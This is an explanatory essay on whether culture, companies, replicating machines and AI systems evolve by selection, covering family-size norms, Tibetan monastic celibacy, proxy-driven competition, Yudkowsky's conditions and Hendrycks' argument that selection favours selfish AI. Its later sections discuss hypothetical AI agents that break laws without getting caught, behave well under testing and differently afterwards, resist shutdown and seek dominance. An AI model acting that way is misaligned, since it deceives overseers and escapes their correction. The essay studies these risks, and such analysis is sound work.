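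How far two objectives diverge depends partly on whether they compete for the same resources. TurnTrout's copy can buy its coffee and leave almost everything else as he would want it. A career and a large family take up many of the same years of a person's life, so a moderate preference for the career can mean having several fewer children. When infants often died and contraception was unreliable, the same preference would have made much less difference to the number of descendants.

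## Whether cultural evolution has an objective of its own

A preference for a career over a large family can become common even if the people who hold it have few children, because children learn what to want from teachers, friends and public figures as well as their parents. Cultural evolution is change in what people learn from one another. If some values attract more learners than others, selection among cultural traits might favour a quantity of its own, as selection among organisms favours inclusive fitness.

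The obvious candidate for an objective is cultural fitness, the number of people who later acquire a cultural trait from its present carriers, whether or not they are the carriers' children. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* uses the same count, defining a role model's "cultural offspring" as the people to whom the role model passes a trait. A chess teacher with no children can have hundreds of cultural offspring.

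### A norm of small families

In a hypothetical village of 200 adults, 100 hold a norm of small families and have one child each, while the other 100 have three each. For simplicity, each child has one parent. Children first take their parent's norm, so 100 of the 400 children, or 25%, favour small families, compared with 50% of the adults. Then the children go to school, where teachers persuade a third of the other 300 to adopt the small-family norm. Now 200 of the 400 children hold it, which brings its share back to 50%.

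Adults in the second group have three times as many children, but the two norms have the same cultural fitness because each has two young holders for every adult holder. If teachers instead converted half of the 300 children, the small-family norm would have 2.5 young holders per adult holder and the large-family norm 1.5, so 62.5% of the young would hold the small-family norm. If teachers converted the same proportion in every generation, that share would settle at 75%, and the average family would shrink from two children to 1.5.

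The Price equation can describe the original example in two ways, depending on which adult counts as a child's "parent". Let *z* be 1 for people who hold the small-family norm and 0 for everyone else.

| Each child is linked to | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in the norm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| its biological parent | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| the adult from whom it took its final norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

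In the first row, selection acts against the norm because its holders have fewer children, and conversion makes up the loss (0.5 × 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.25). In the second row, the converted children count as descendants of the teachers who persuaded them, so neither norm has an advantage. Both rows are correct. Birth determines who a person's genetic parents are, but a researcher studying culture has to find out who influenced whom before asking what selection favours.

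### When people change what they learn

Some cultural changes do not come from selection. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. He scored each song by its entropy, which is high when the next note is hard to predict and low when the song repeats itself and is easy to learn.

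In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, complex songs brought prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified them. Average entropy fell in almost the same way in all three, although selection favoured simple songs in the first, neither kind in the second and complex songs in the third.

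Songs can change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. Suppose half the singers have songs with a complexity of 10 and the other half 6, so the average is 8. The complex singers have a relative fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8. Selection alone raises the average by (0.5 × 1.2 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 6) − 8 = 0.4. But if learners' songs are 1 point simpler than the ones they learned, the average falls by 0.6, to 7.4.

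This makes it hard to claim that culture maximises cultural fitness. In the example, complexity attracts learners, yet the songs are becoming less complex. Average cultural fitness can't rise in Nettle's simulations, because 1,000 learners with five teachers each always make an average of five links per teacher. Only the traits that attract learners could increase, and people's changes to the songs can prevent that too.

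Cells copy DNA regardless of what it encodes, but people rebuild a song or story from memory, usually for purposes of their own, so their changes tend to go in the same direction. Experimenters have shown how strong this tendency is by passing material along a chain in which each person learns only from the one before. Everyone has exactly one learner, so selection is impossible, but within a few steps grammar becomes regular and rhythms found in music around the world emerge.

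Both terms can also move culture towards or away from genetic fitness. Nettle considers the trait of doing whatever leads to the most surviving children in a given environment. Learning from the most influential people spreads this trait if they also have the most children, but makes it rarer if they gained their influence by putting a career first, which is one possible explanation for small families. People's inborn tastes can also pull culture back towards what used to raise fitness, for instance when learners drop a rule that forbids them to comfort their babies. In that case the improvement comes from past genetic selection, not from culture.

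### Selection through children and selection through learners

Micheletti (2020) argues in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission* that confusion arises because a practice can spread in two ways. It may help its carriers have more children, who then learn it, or it may attract more learners however many children its carriers have. Following Birch, he calls these Cultural Selection 1 and Cultural Selection 2. A better hunting bow might spread mainly because archers who use it have more surviving children, while a fashion in clothes might spread mainly through imitation.

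When a practice spreads through its effect on how many children people have, selection favours the same quantity as in genetic evolution, though inheritance works differently. For example, children might learn the practice from neighbours as well as from their parents. Micheletti expects such a practice to evolve in the same direction as a gene with the same effects, as long as people have no bias about which version they learn from others, though the size of the effect may differ. When a practice spreads by gaining more learners, selection is not tied to reproduction and can favour practices that lower it.

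### Tibetan monks and their brothers

Lifelong religious celibacy is hard to explain if culture promotes reproduction. It could last because monks help their relatives reproduce, or because monasteries keep recruiting other people's sons. Some researchers also suggest that such a large sacrifice persuades onlookers that believers are sincere, which helps the religion and its rules of cooperation spread.

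Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied 530 households of Amdo Tibetan farmers and herders in western China, where parents until recently often sent a young son to the monastery. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as only sons. The researchers think this is because a monk's brothers face less competition for the family's wealth. The brothers' wives also had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women.

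In a model by Micheletti and colleagues, boys who become celibate withdraw from competition for a limited number of chances to reproduce. If a share *x* of boys become monks, each remaining boy reproduces 1/(1 − *x*) times as much as the average boy, monks included, and one more monk gives up that amount. The loss is about 1 when monks are very rare, 1.25 when a fifth of boys are monks and 2 when half are. Parents in the model are equally related to all their sons, so a son's celibacy raises their inclusive fitness as long as his brothers gain more than he loses. If the brothers' gain stayed at 1.25, celibacy would stop spreading at one boy in five.

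The boy's own interests are different. By Hamilton's rule, his brothers' children count half as much as his own, so celibacy would serve his interests only if his brothers gained more than twice as many children as he gave up. Micheletti and colleagues conclude that selection can favour celibacy only if parents make the decision. In these villages, parents made or strongly influenced it, and boys entered the monastery at about 7 to 10 years old.

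The data fit this account less well than the headline figure suggests. In *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) pointed out that if a monk's brother has 1.75 times as many children as he otherwise would, this is too small a gain to increase the number of grandchildren in a family with two sons. If a man without a monk brother has one unit of children, two brothers have 2 units when neither is a monk, but 1.75 when one is. With three sons, one monk does increase the total, since the other two have 3.5 units instead of the 3 that all three would have had. But the government had limited these families to three children since the late 1980s, and families with two sons and a daughter should outnumber families with three sons by about three to one.

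Von Pein and colleagues also questioned a finding that men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. The comparison included men with no sons and men with only one, who was unlikely to become a monk. The researchers had withheld some of the data for privacy reasons, so von Pein and colleagues asked them to repeat the analysis with only fathers of at least two sons.

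*Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compares how many grandchildren 236 fathers had. Those with a monk son had about 14% more than those without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% fewer to 51% more, so the result is compatible with a gain, a modest loss or no difference.

Their reply to the point about two sons is better. Among first-born men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. Younger brothers who were not monks averaged only 0.45 children, compared with 1.08 for first-borns, so a family gave up fewer grandchildren by sending a younger son. On those averages, two lay brothers would have 1.53 children between them, and the brother of a monk would have about 1.72. The family breaks even if the elder brother has 1.42 times as many children,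 but the confidence interval for the 1.59 runs from 1.12 to 2.27, so it includes values below break-even. The 2017 survey also included men born as late as 2000, and some younger brothers had hardly begun to have children. If they eventually have as many as their elders, the break-even figure goes back up to 2.

Micheletti and colleagues add that fathers of monks should have more grandchildren only while celibacy is below its equilibrium level. At equilibrium, having a monk son should make no difference. This is sound theory, but it means that either more grandchildren or no difference would fit the model, and only a clear loss of grandchildren would count against it. The researchers also point out that modern limits on births may hide how the practice worked when it arose.

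Later studies have examined more than the number of children. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* followed Amdo Tibetans for seven years and found lower mortality among older people with a monk in their household. The theory also predicts that celibacy should be more common in whichever sex is more expensive for a family to marry off. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* tests this across societies and links celibacy to how families arrange marriages and pass on wealth.

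von Pein and colleagues also object to using a model of genetic inheritance for a custom that people learn. Micheletti and colleagues answer that the model is meant to show whose interests the custom serves, and that people can accept or reject what they learn according to how well it works for them. Parents would not need to think about inclusive fitness to do this. They might only want to keep the herd undivided, and have more grandchildren as a result. But if that is why the custom lasts, culture has supplied a new way of serving an old biological objective, and it has no separate objective here.

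### Relatedness through shared ideas

Hamilton's rule can also apply to learned behaviour if *r* measures how strongly two people's cultural traits are associated. Birch calls this cultural relatedness in *The philosophy of social evolution*. He starts with an unrealistic case in which children learn only from their parents and take a random sample of their parents' ideas. A belief that one should help others can then spread if its holders help people who are more likely than average to share it, because those people then have more children, who learn the belief from them.

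Suppose that sparing a stranger's life leaves a person with 0.1 fewer children on average, because the stranger may later attack or steal, and lets the stranger have one extra child. If their genetic relatedness is 0.01, a gene for mercy declines, because *rb* is only 0.01, which is less than 0.1. If their cultural relatedness for a belief in mercy is 0.2, *rb* is 0.2 and the belief spreads. Birch says the rule still holds if children acquire a blend of their parents' beliefs instead of an exact copy.

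Birch uses the idea of cultural relatedness to explain how humans came to live in tribes of thousands. Chimpanzees kill intruders from other groups, but early humans must at some point have begun to tolerate people from neighbouring bands. Studies of present-day hunter-gatherers suggest that so many people move between bands that genetic relatedness within each band is low. However, Coren Apicella and colleagues found that even friends of friends resemble each other in how cooperative they are. Strangers from the next camp might therefore have been culturally related enough for peaceful beliefs to spread. Birch calls this hypothesis speculative and unconfirmed.

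The theory is harder to extend to people who learn from friends and teachers. Birch thinks he can adapt tools from the study of bacteria, which can acquire genes from their neighbours, but says the theory is at an early stage. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, is more sceptical, arguing that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong and that inclusive fitness has little bearing on much of the evidence about whether competition between cultural groups shaped human behaviour.

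Even if the theory succeeds, each cultural trait may have its own inclusive fitness. Full sisters have a relatedness of 1/2 for almost every gene, so selection on most of a woman's genes favours the same amount of help to her sister. Cultural relatedness can differ from one trait to another. If the sisters share a religion but not their politics, selection on religious ideas might favour more help between them than selection on political ideas would. A person's culture would then lack the unity of purpose that makes it reasonable to treat an organism as designed for one thing.

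### Profit, citations and other proxy measures

Institutions can make selection more uniform by ranking everyone on the same scale. Universities compare researchers by publications, schools compare pupils by test scores, and investors compare companies by profit. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) proposes that such a proxy measure plays the role of fitness. The highest-scoring practices spread because the people who use them keep their positions and train their successors.

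The measure used to judge an institution is only a rough guide to how well it serves its purpose. According to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A hospital can treat more patients without making them healthier, and a researcher can publish more by checking results less carefully.

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed in a model that this can happen even if nobody tries to exploit the measure and every scientist keeps using, in good faith, the methods they learned. Suppose careless laboratories publish ten papers a year and careful ones five, and students get jobs in proportion to their laboratory's output. If each kind starts with half the field, careless laboratories make up 67% of it after one academic generation and 80% after two.

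Braganza adds people's own motives to this kind of selection. In his model, people choose how hard to work to do well on the measure, but they also care somewhat about the institution's real goal. He represents practices on a plane and sets the angle between the directions of the measure and the goal. The cosine of that angle gives the effect on the goal of a practice aimed purely at the measure. At 60 degrees, each unit of performance on the measure adds half a unit to the goal, and at 120 degrees it takes half a unit away.

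People who score too low risk losing their place to someone who learned from a winner. If this were the only force, practices would come to serve the measure alone. Braganza finds that people's concern for the goal can limit this, but that competition can still leave them unable to pursue a goal they all share, which he calls "lock-in". Economists often assume that a company with badly chosen bonuses will lose out to a better-run rival, but he doubts that anything similar corrects a whole scientific or economic system.

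### Can anyone measure these quantities in advance?

If cultural evolution had an objective comparable to inclusive fitness, researchers should be able to define it without first looking at what spread. It should also be the same for different traits and help predict what people value. The number of surviving children meets the first condition, because researchers can count it from registers whatever the children later believe.

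Learners are much harder to count. The sounds of a first language may pass fairly clearly from older speakers to young children. But when two scientists develop a theory by correcting each other's drafts, each influences the other many times, so neither is the other's ancestor. Treating songs as the individuals, with earlier performances as parents of later ones, avoids this two-way influence. But a performance may draw a little on hundreds of others, and Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that having too many parents amounts to having none.

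A further difficulty is that cultural fitness depends on when researchers measure it. A populist policy may win many supporters when people first hear about it and lose them once they discuss it. Its fitness is high if a researcher counts first converts and low if she counts people who still support it a year later.

Official proxy measures are easier to test, because anyone can look up a researcher's citations before knowing who will get the next professorship. Braganza's general definition treats the proxy as a summary of whatever makes competitors successful in a system, which may include several familiar measures. The claim that selection favours this proxy is testable if researchers name the measure first, but it is true by definition if they can identify the proxy only by seeing who succeeds.

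### One measure for each kind of trait

Cultural traits also improve by different standards. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reviewed research on how culture builds on earlier inventions. They found that nearly every definition requires traits to improve, but that theorists have neglected what "fitness" means. A knife improves by becoming sharper and a migration route by becoming shorter. Knowledge of quantum physics may bring a salary and status but not children, so they suggest wealth or status as measures of cultural fitness. Both differ from the number of people who learn a trait, since a rich person may have few imitators.

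New inventions create new standards. Nobody could judge a car tyre before there were cars, and once there were, manufacturers quickly explored better designs. Mesoudi and Thornton think this ability to create new measures may help explain human success, because it lets culture develop without a close tie to inclusive fitness. It also means that cultural evolution can itself change the quantity that selection favours. For example, citations can act as fitness for research methods while universities hire by them, though they don't affect which lullabies spread.

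### From what spreads to what people want

A practice can spread without anyone valuing it for its own sake. Someone may copy a celebrity's haircut because he likes it, or only because he hopes it will make him popular. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe two ways people come to value such practices for their own sake.

One way is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before a reward. In one experiment, rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar solution. The researchers then gave the rats the sugar together with a chemical that made them ill, which normally puts rats off a food. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, although no sugar followed, so they seemed to want the cue itself. The other way is imitation. Plastic discs did not improve young children's performance until the children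 saw others receiving them.

Together, these processes could lead people to value a measure for its own sake. A young scientist whose papers bring praise and job offers, and who sees admired colleagues pursue publications, may come to want publications even when they no longer help her career. No one has directly tested Rigoli and Lennon's theory on such cases. Their historical examples, such as peasants who came to want more freedom after the Black Death, illustrate the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

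They argue that learned values usually change in adaptive ways, because new values form around whatever now leads to food, company and other innate rewards, while imitation keeps people from abandoning old values too quickly. But innate rewards only roughly track fitness, so values that form around them can lower fitness, as the pursuit of status may do in rich countries.

The number of people who learn a value is, on its own, a poor basis for predicting which values will spread, because it leaves open what makes a value attractive. We can make a narrower prediction from the proxy measure an institution uses. If universities began to hire researchers by how often their results replicate, careful methods should spread as new researchers replaced old ones. But scientists who had learned to love publishing for its own sake might keep wanting to publish for the rest of their careers.

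## Whether firms, machines and AI systems evolve by selection

Companies and machines compete, but in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that there is often far too little selection pressure to build anything. He quotes Perry Metzger, who thought that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravity, since some selection pressure exists as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics.

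### What it takes to build something complex

Selection builds complex adaptations slowly. A new gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, this takes about 768 generations, and only then can selection reliably favour a second gene that is useless without the first. Yudkowsky therefore lists demanding conditions, which companies meet to very different degrees:

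1. The entities replicate. Companies occasionally spin off new ones.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially. Those of companies clearly do.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce. Some companies go bankrupt early, while others last and found several more.
4. The same characteristics keep going with higher reproduction. A company's strengths may stop helping when technology or customers change.
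5. Distant descendants closely resemble their ancestors. Companies do badly here, because much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, and a chief executive cannot split in two.
6. New individuals often replace a large part of the population. Many companies last for decades.
7. All this continues for many generations. Yudkowsky thinks that companies have had ten at most.

Poor inheritance limits what selection can achieve, however long it continues. Suppose bankruptcies remove the worst firms in each generation, leaving survivors that are 1 point better run than the group they came from. If each new firm keeps half of its parent's lead over the industry's original standard, the average lead is 0.5 points after one generation, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never exceeds 1. If new firms kept 99% of the lead, it could grow towards 99 points. DNA copying gets only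 about one base in a hundred million wrong per generation, so organisms can accumulate improvements for millions of generations.

The complex features of companies come mainly from the people who design them, rather than from selection. Yudkowsky compares the two contributions in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If one firm in eight survives, selection has supplied about three bits, but a production system might take a thousand bits to specify. He compares bankruptcy to the disappearance of short-lived stars from the night sky. The stars we see are more likely to be long-lived, but new stars don't inherit a long life from them, so nobody expects stars to develop parts that help them burn longer.

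Some commenters on the post thought that he had chosen the wrong unit of selection. Companies copy each other's ideas without anything like reproduction, and one commenter cited Eric Beinhocker's argument in *The Origin of Wealth* that the business plan is what evolves. Another doubted that people copy plans accurately, since the same plan means different things to different people. But people can copy documents and software exactly. A restaurant chain could give a thousand branches the same manual, watch which local changes raised sales and add those to the next edition. That would be selection with accurate inheritance, but if head office writes the changes itself, the design still comes from people.

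Even Yudkowsky's list of conditions may be incomplete. A later summary of the post adds a continuing source of new variation, without which selection ends once the best existing type has taken over. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that the standard conditions are enough for limited evolution but not for the open-ended kind seen in nature. In simulated evolution so far, more processing eventually brings smaller and smaller gains.

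### Replicators that hardly vary

Yudkowsky's other example is a hypothetical nanodevice that builds copies of itself atom by atom. Such devices could copy their instructions exactly for thousands of generations, so they would have reliable inheritance. They would still hardly evolve if their designers followed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and encrypted the instructions so that changing a single bit scrambled the whole decrypted text. A copying error would then produce a device that doesn't work instead of one that works slightly differently. All the working devices would therefore have the same instructions, with no variation for selection to act on.

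A commenter asked why a simple check for copying errors would not be enough. Another suggested that an error could disable the check and leave a mutant that still worked, whereas a device with a damaged decryption routine could not read its instructions.

Some errors could pass from device to device without changing the instructions. A robot arm that leaves out one carbon atom might build an arm with the same fault, which would build another. Suppose the fault cuts the time a device needs to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The correlation between the fault and faster copying would be perfect. But the Price equation uses covariance, which also depends on the size of the difference and would be tiny here, because the copying times differ by only one part in a hundred million.

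The faulty devices would need about 100 million doublings to double their numbers relative to the others. They would run out of material long before that. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a single device that doubled 266 times would use them all even if each device were only one atom. After that, new devices could appear only as old ones broke up. Yudkowsky imagines devices that consume the Earth and then sit there, with the Sun dying before another generation has passed.

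This is a good answer to the comparison with gravity, because it describes competing replicators that designers have almost entirely protected from selection, but it does not show that designers will choose to protect them. One commenter expected them not to, because encrypted devices would have to keep decrypting their instructions and could not adapt to new dangers.

### What one round of selection can do

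Another commenter accepted that the conditions might be necessary for complex structures, but pointed out that selection can matter without building any. For example, nanodevices might copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single error could then produce a device whose descendants lack that circuit and keep copying.

If a million ordinary devices have stopped and the mutant's descendants double every 1,000 seconds, the mutants outnumber the rest after 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. They have lost a part and gained no new adaptation. Careless laboratories could take over a scientific field in the same way, although selection did not create careless methods.

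Yudkowsky's conditions therefore give strong reason to doubt that competition among companies or machines will produce intricate designs that nobody intended. They give much less reason to doubt that competition will make an existing type dominant, including one that most people don't want. Both claims appear in arguments about AI.

### The argument that selection will make AI selfish

People who worry that advanced AI will protect itself and seek power usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the view that an AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if it stays switched on and has more resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that they neglect selection, which has certainly produced selfish creatures and can work in computers as well as in cells. He thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions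 about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old models, train new ones on their output or reuse their architecture and data. Systems also spread at different rates, because people copy or imitate the more useful ones. A design can spread this way without anything like birth, as Chrome's did when Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and based Edge on the same technology as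 Google's browser.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken human control over this process. He thinks companies will check an AI's work carefully at first, then less as months pass without mistakes, and eventually hand over whole decisions because their rivals do. Suppose some companies tell their agents "don't break the law" and others say "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents given the second instruction have more options, so Hendrycks expects them to do better on average. AI generations can also be very short, and he thinks millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime.

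Such a change requires little. If 1% of agents have the looser instruction and their numbers grow 10% more than the others' in each round of purchases, they make up about half of all agents after 48 rounds. No agent has to develop a new ability, so Yudkowsky's objections to complex adaptation do not apply.

Hendrycks supports the second premise with the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. This makes the mother ready to mate sooner, so a gene for caring for all cubs would leave fewer copies. Selection can favour altruism towards relatives or those who reciprocate, but Hendrycks doubts that either kind would protect humans from AI systems superior to them in every way.

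Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. By that standard, an AI that replaces a worker can count as selfish even if it does exactly what its owner asks and would never resist being switched off. This broad definition makes it easier to defend the premise that selection favours selfish agents, but the danger Hendrycks describes comes from agents that deceive people and seek power. Selection could favour whatever gets copied without favouring those agents in particular, so the premise does not establish the danger.

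### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selection under these conditions alone tends to produce selfishness. Dogs meet them too, since they vary, inherit their temperament and have different numbers of puppies. But breeders kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich think that only blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides which variants reproduce, has the general tendency towards selfishness that Hendrycks describes.

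They place AI development in what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space. Each dimension of the space is a way in which a process can be more or less like the standard cases of evolution by natural selection. The spread of a computer virus that never mutates is a marginal case, and so is the growth of an empire, which expands without having offspring. AI development differs from the standard cases in several ways:

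| Dimension | Standard cases in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What determines which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, without foresight | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

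The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich, because random variation can still produce a tame animal if people choose which variants to keep. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By that test, most house cats are only partly domesticated, because they choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop and release.

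A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a shorter essay on the paper, Boudry points out that long domestication has not removed older instincts, since dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter. But he argues that governments competing for military power would have no use for systems that turn on their makers.

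### Whether markets select for safety

Hendrycks could reply that no single breeder controls the process. Each company may want obedient AI, yet competition may lead them all to release something else. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries where competition did not have this effect. Flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy, although critics predicted that competing operators would neglect safety.

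In the earlier example, regulation would work by changing which agents multiply. The agents told not to get caught grew 10% per round relative to the others. If inspectors found and withdrew one in ten of them each round, their relative growth would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and they would slowly disappear. If inspectors found only one in twenty, it would be 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and they would still take over.

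The outcome therefore depends on how often people notice the bad trait and whether they have a reason to act. Airline passengers notice crashes because they are public, and have a reason to act because they are the ones who die. A company whose AI agent cheats other people may profit from it and have no wish to look closely. Boudry and Friederich's examples therefore show that competition can favour safety under good rules, but they offer limited reassurance about harms to third parties.

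They acknowledge two further differences between AI and nuclear reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every way it could fail, whereas nuclear regulators can concentrate on known dangers such as a loss of coolant. Engineers also understand the inner workings of AI systems much less well than those of a reactor. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders could choose the gentlest animals without knowing anything about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders' ignorance did not make selection favour selfishness.

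Unlike a crop such as the potato, an AI that understood how people were selecting AIs could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide its motives only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

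But selfishness could spread without building up gradually. Training might produce a selfish system by accident, and if testers could not tell it from a harmless one, its developer might run millions of copies. Boudry and Friederich would not call this Darwinian. Under the Price equation, it would still count as selection if the system's hidden selfishness made it more likely to be copied, for instance by helping it win customers. The system would then resemble the nanodevices that lost their stopping circuit.

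Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would probably favour systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", after farm animals that escape and breed in the wild.

They do not think that losing human control would always lead to blind selection, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could plan its own successors. This argument is convincing for a single AI with no rivals. But if many AIs planned their own successors, the ones whose plans led to the most copies would still become more common, as Harris's model of self-designing AI assumes.

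### AI that helps to build AI

Boudry and Friederich supported the comparison with domestication by pointing out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own. But AI companies use existing models to help write code and prepare training data for new ones, and OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher.

Using AI for AI research changes who designs the systems, but selection also depends on which systems people or machines copy, and how often. A company could hand all its research to AI while its managers still chose every model it released, just as a breeder can choose among puppies without designing them. So even if AI did a quarter of a company's research, that would not mean AI was a quarter of the way to evolving without human control.

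AI's share of the work matters more for inheritance. Hendrycks lists designing new systems and creating their training data among the ways an AI could pass on its traits. A model that prepared some of its successor's training data, for example, might pass on habits that no person had chosen. Selection would favour such a habit only if models with it shaped more successors, or ran in more copies, than models without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare several lines of models and record which traits each line passed on and who decided how many copies to run.

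## What selection among self-reproducing machines would maximise

A line of AI models can spread because people run many copies of its current members, or because those members design successors that people run in even greater numbers. Harris works out what happens when one line has the first advantage and a rival has the second. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, instead consider machines that copy themselves exactly and that firms buy and sell.

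### Programs on a branching tree

Harris starts with one program that proposes successors, which then propose their own. A program may propose several designs, each with some probability, so the possible histories form a tree. Many designs are possible. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, and although nearly all of them would crash, Harris expects many others to be able to design successors.

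People control the computers, though not what a program proposes. A program's fitness, *f*, is the amount of computing that people allot to its successors. They might base that amount on how well the program does some other job, or on their opinion of the program after talking to it.

Let *Z*(*s*) be the size of a program's lineage after *s* steps, starting from 1. Each step multiplies the lineage by the average fitness of its current members:

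*Z*(*s* + 1) = *Z*(*s*) × average fitness at step *s*

The lineage exponent, *g*, is the long-run average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation:

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup> as *s* → ∞

Computing power is limited, so lineages cannot grow without end. But the limit scales all of them down in the same proportion, which leaves their shares of the total unchanged.

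Suppose a population starts with one copy each of programs A and B. Program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5.

| Step | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 43% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.375 | 53% |
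| 10 | 3 | 38.4 | 93% |

B's lineage is larger from the fourth step on, and its share approaches 100%. A's exponent is the limit of 3<sup>1/*s*</sup>, which is 1, and B's is 1.5. A higher exponent multiplies a lineage again in every generation, while a head start multiplies it only once. So even if A's own fitness were 3 million, B's lineage would overtake A's at step 38.

Bad generations also lower the exponent. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an exponent of only 1, for the same reason that selection went against the animals whose offspring all depended on the same weather.

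Along any line of descent, the exponent can only stay the same or fall, because a program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants. Harris illustrates this with a program of fitness 1 that is equally likely to propose a successor of fitness 1.5 or 0.5. The change in fitness, up or down, then halves at each step, to 0.25, 0.125, and so on. The descendants of the 1.5 program can approach a fitness of 2, but those of the 0.5 program can never get past 1. In the long run, the only lineages left are those in which every successor was the fitter of the two possibilities.

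The exponent does not always determine which lineage takes over. Two lineages can have the same exponent even though one of them dies out. If the first has a constant fitness of 1 and the second has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the second keeps shrinking relative to the first, but too slowly to affect its exponent. Some lineages have no exponent, because their average growth keeps swinging between a higher and a lower value over longer and longer periods. For these, Harris uses upper and lower exponents, and a lineage is certain to take over only if its lower exponent exceeds its rivals' upper exponents.

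*An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness predicts most, but not all, long-term outcomes. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment by Barnett and colleagues (2025), who forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a highly mutable stretch of DNA that works like a switch and let the lineage adapt repeatedly. Present fitness probably predicts long-term success better in yeast than it would in self-designing programs, because yeast usually resemble their parents.

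### Whether fitness rises

Average fitness can fall under selection in Harris's model. In the example of A and B, it starts at 2. One step later, there are three programs of fitness 1 for every program of fitness 1.5, so the average is 1.125. It then climbs back towards 1.5. In the Price equation for the first step, selection contributes +0.5 to the change in average fitness, and the difference between the programs and their successors contributes −1.375. If every program designed a successor half as fit as itself, average fitness would fall towards zero, since people can only choose among the successors they get.

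Making sure that programs sometimes copy themselves gives only a weak guarantee against this. Suppose every program has at least a 10% chance of proposing a successor as fit as itself, for instance an exact copy, and the highest fitness that any descendant of the first program can reach is 2. Exact copies of a program with fitness 2 would then multiply by at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per generation. Harris proves that the whole population's long-run growth factor also cannot be lower than 0.2, but average fitness can keep swinging up and down forever.

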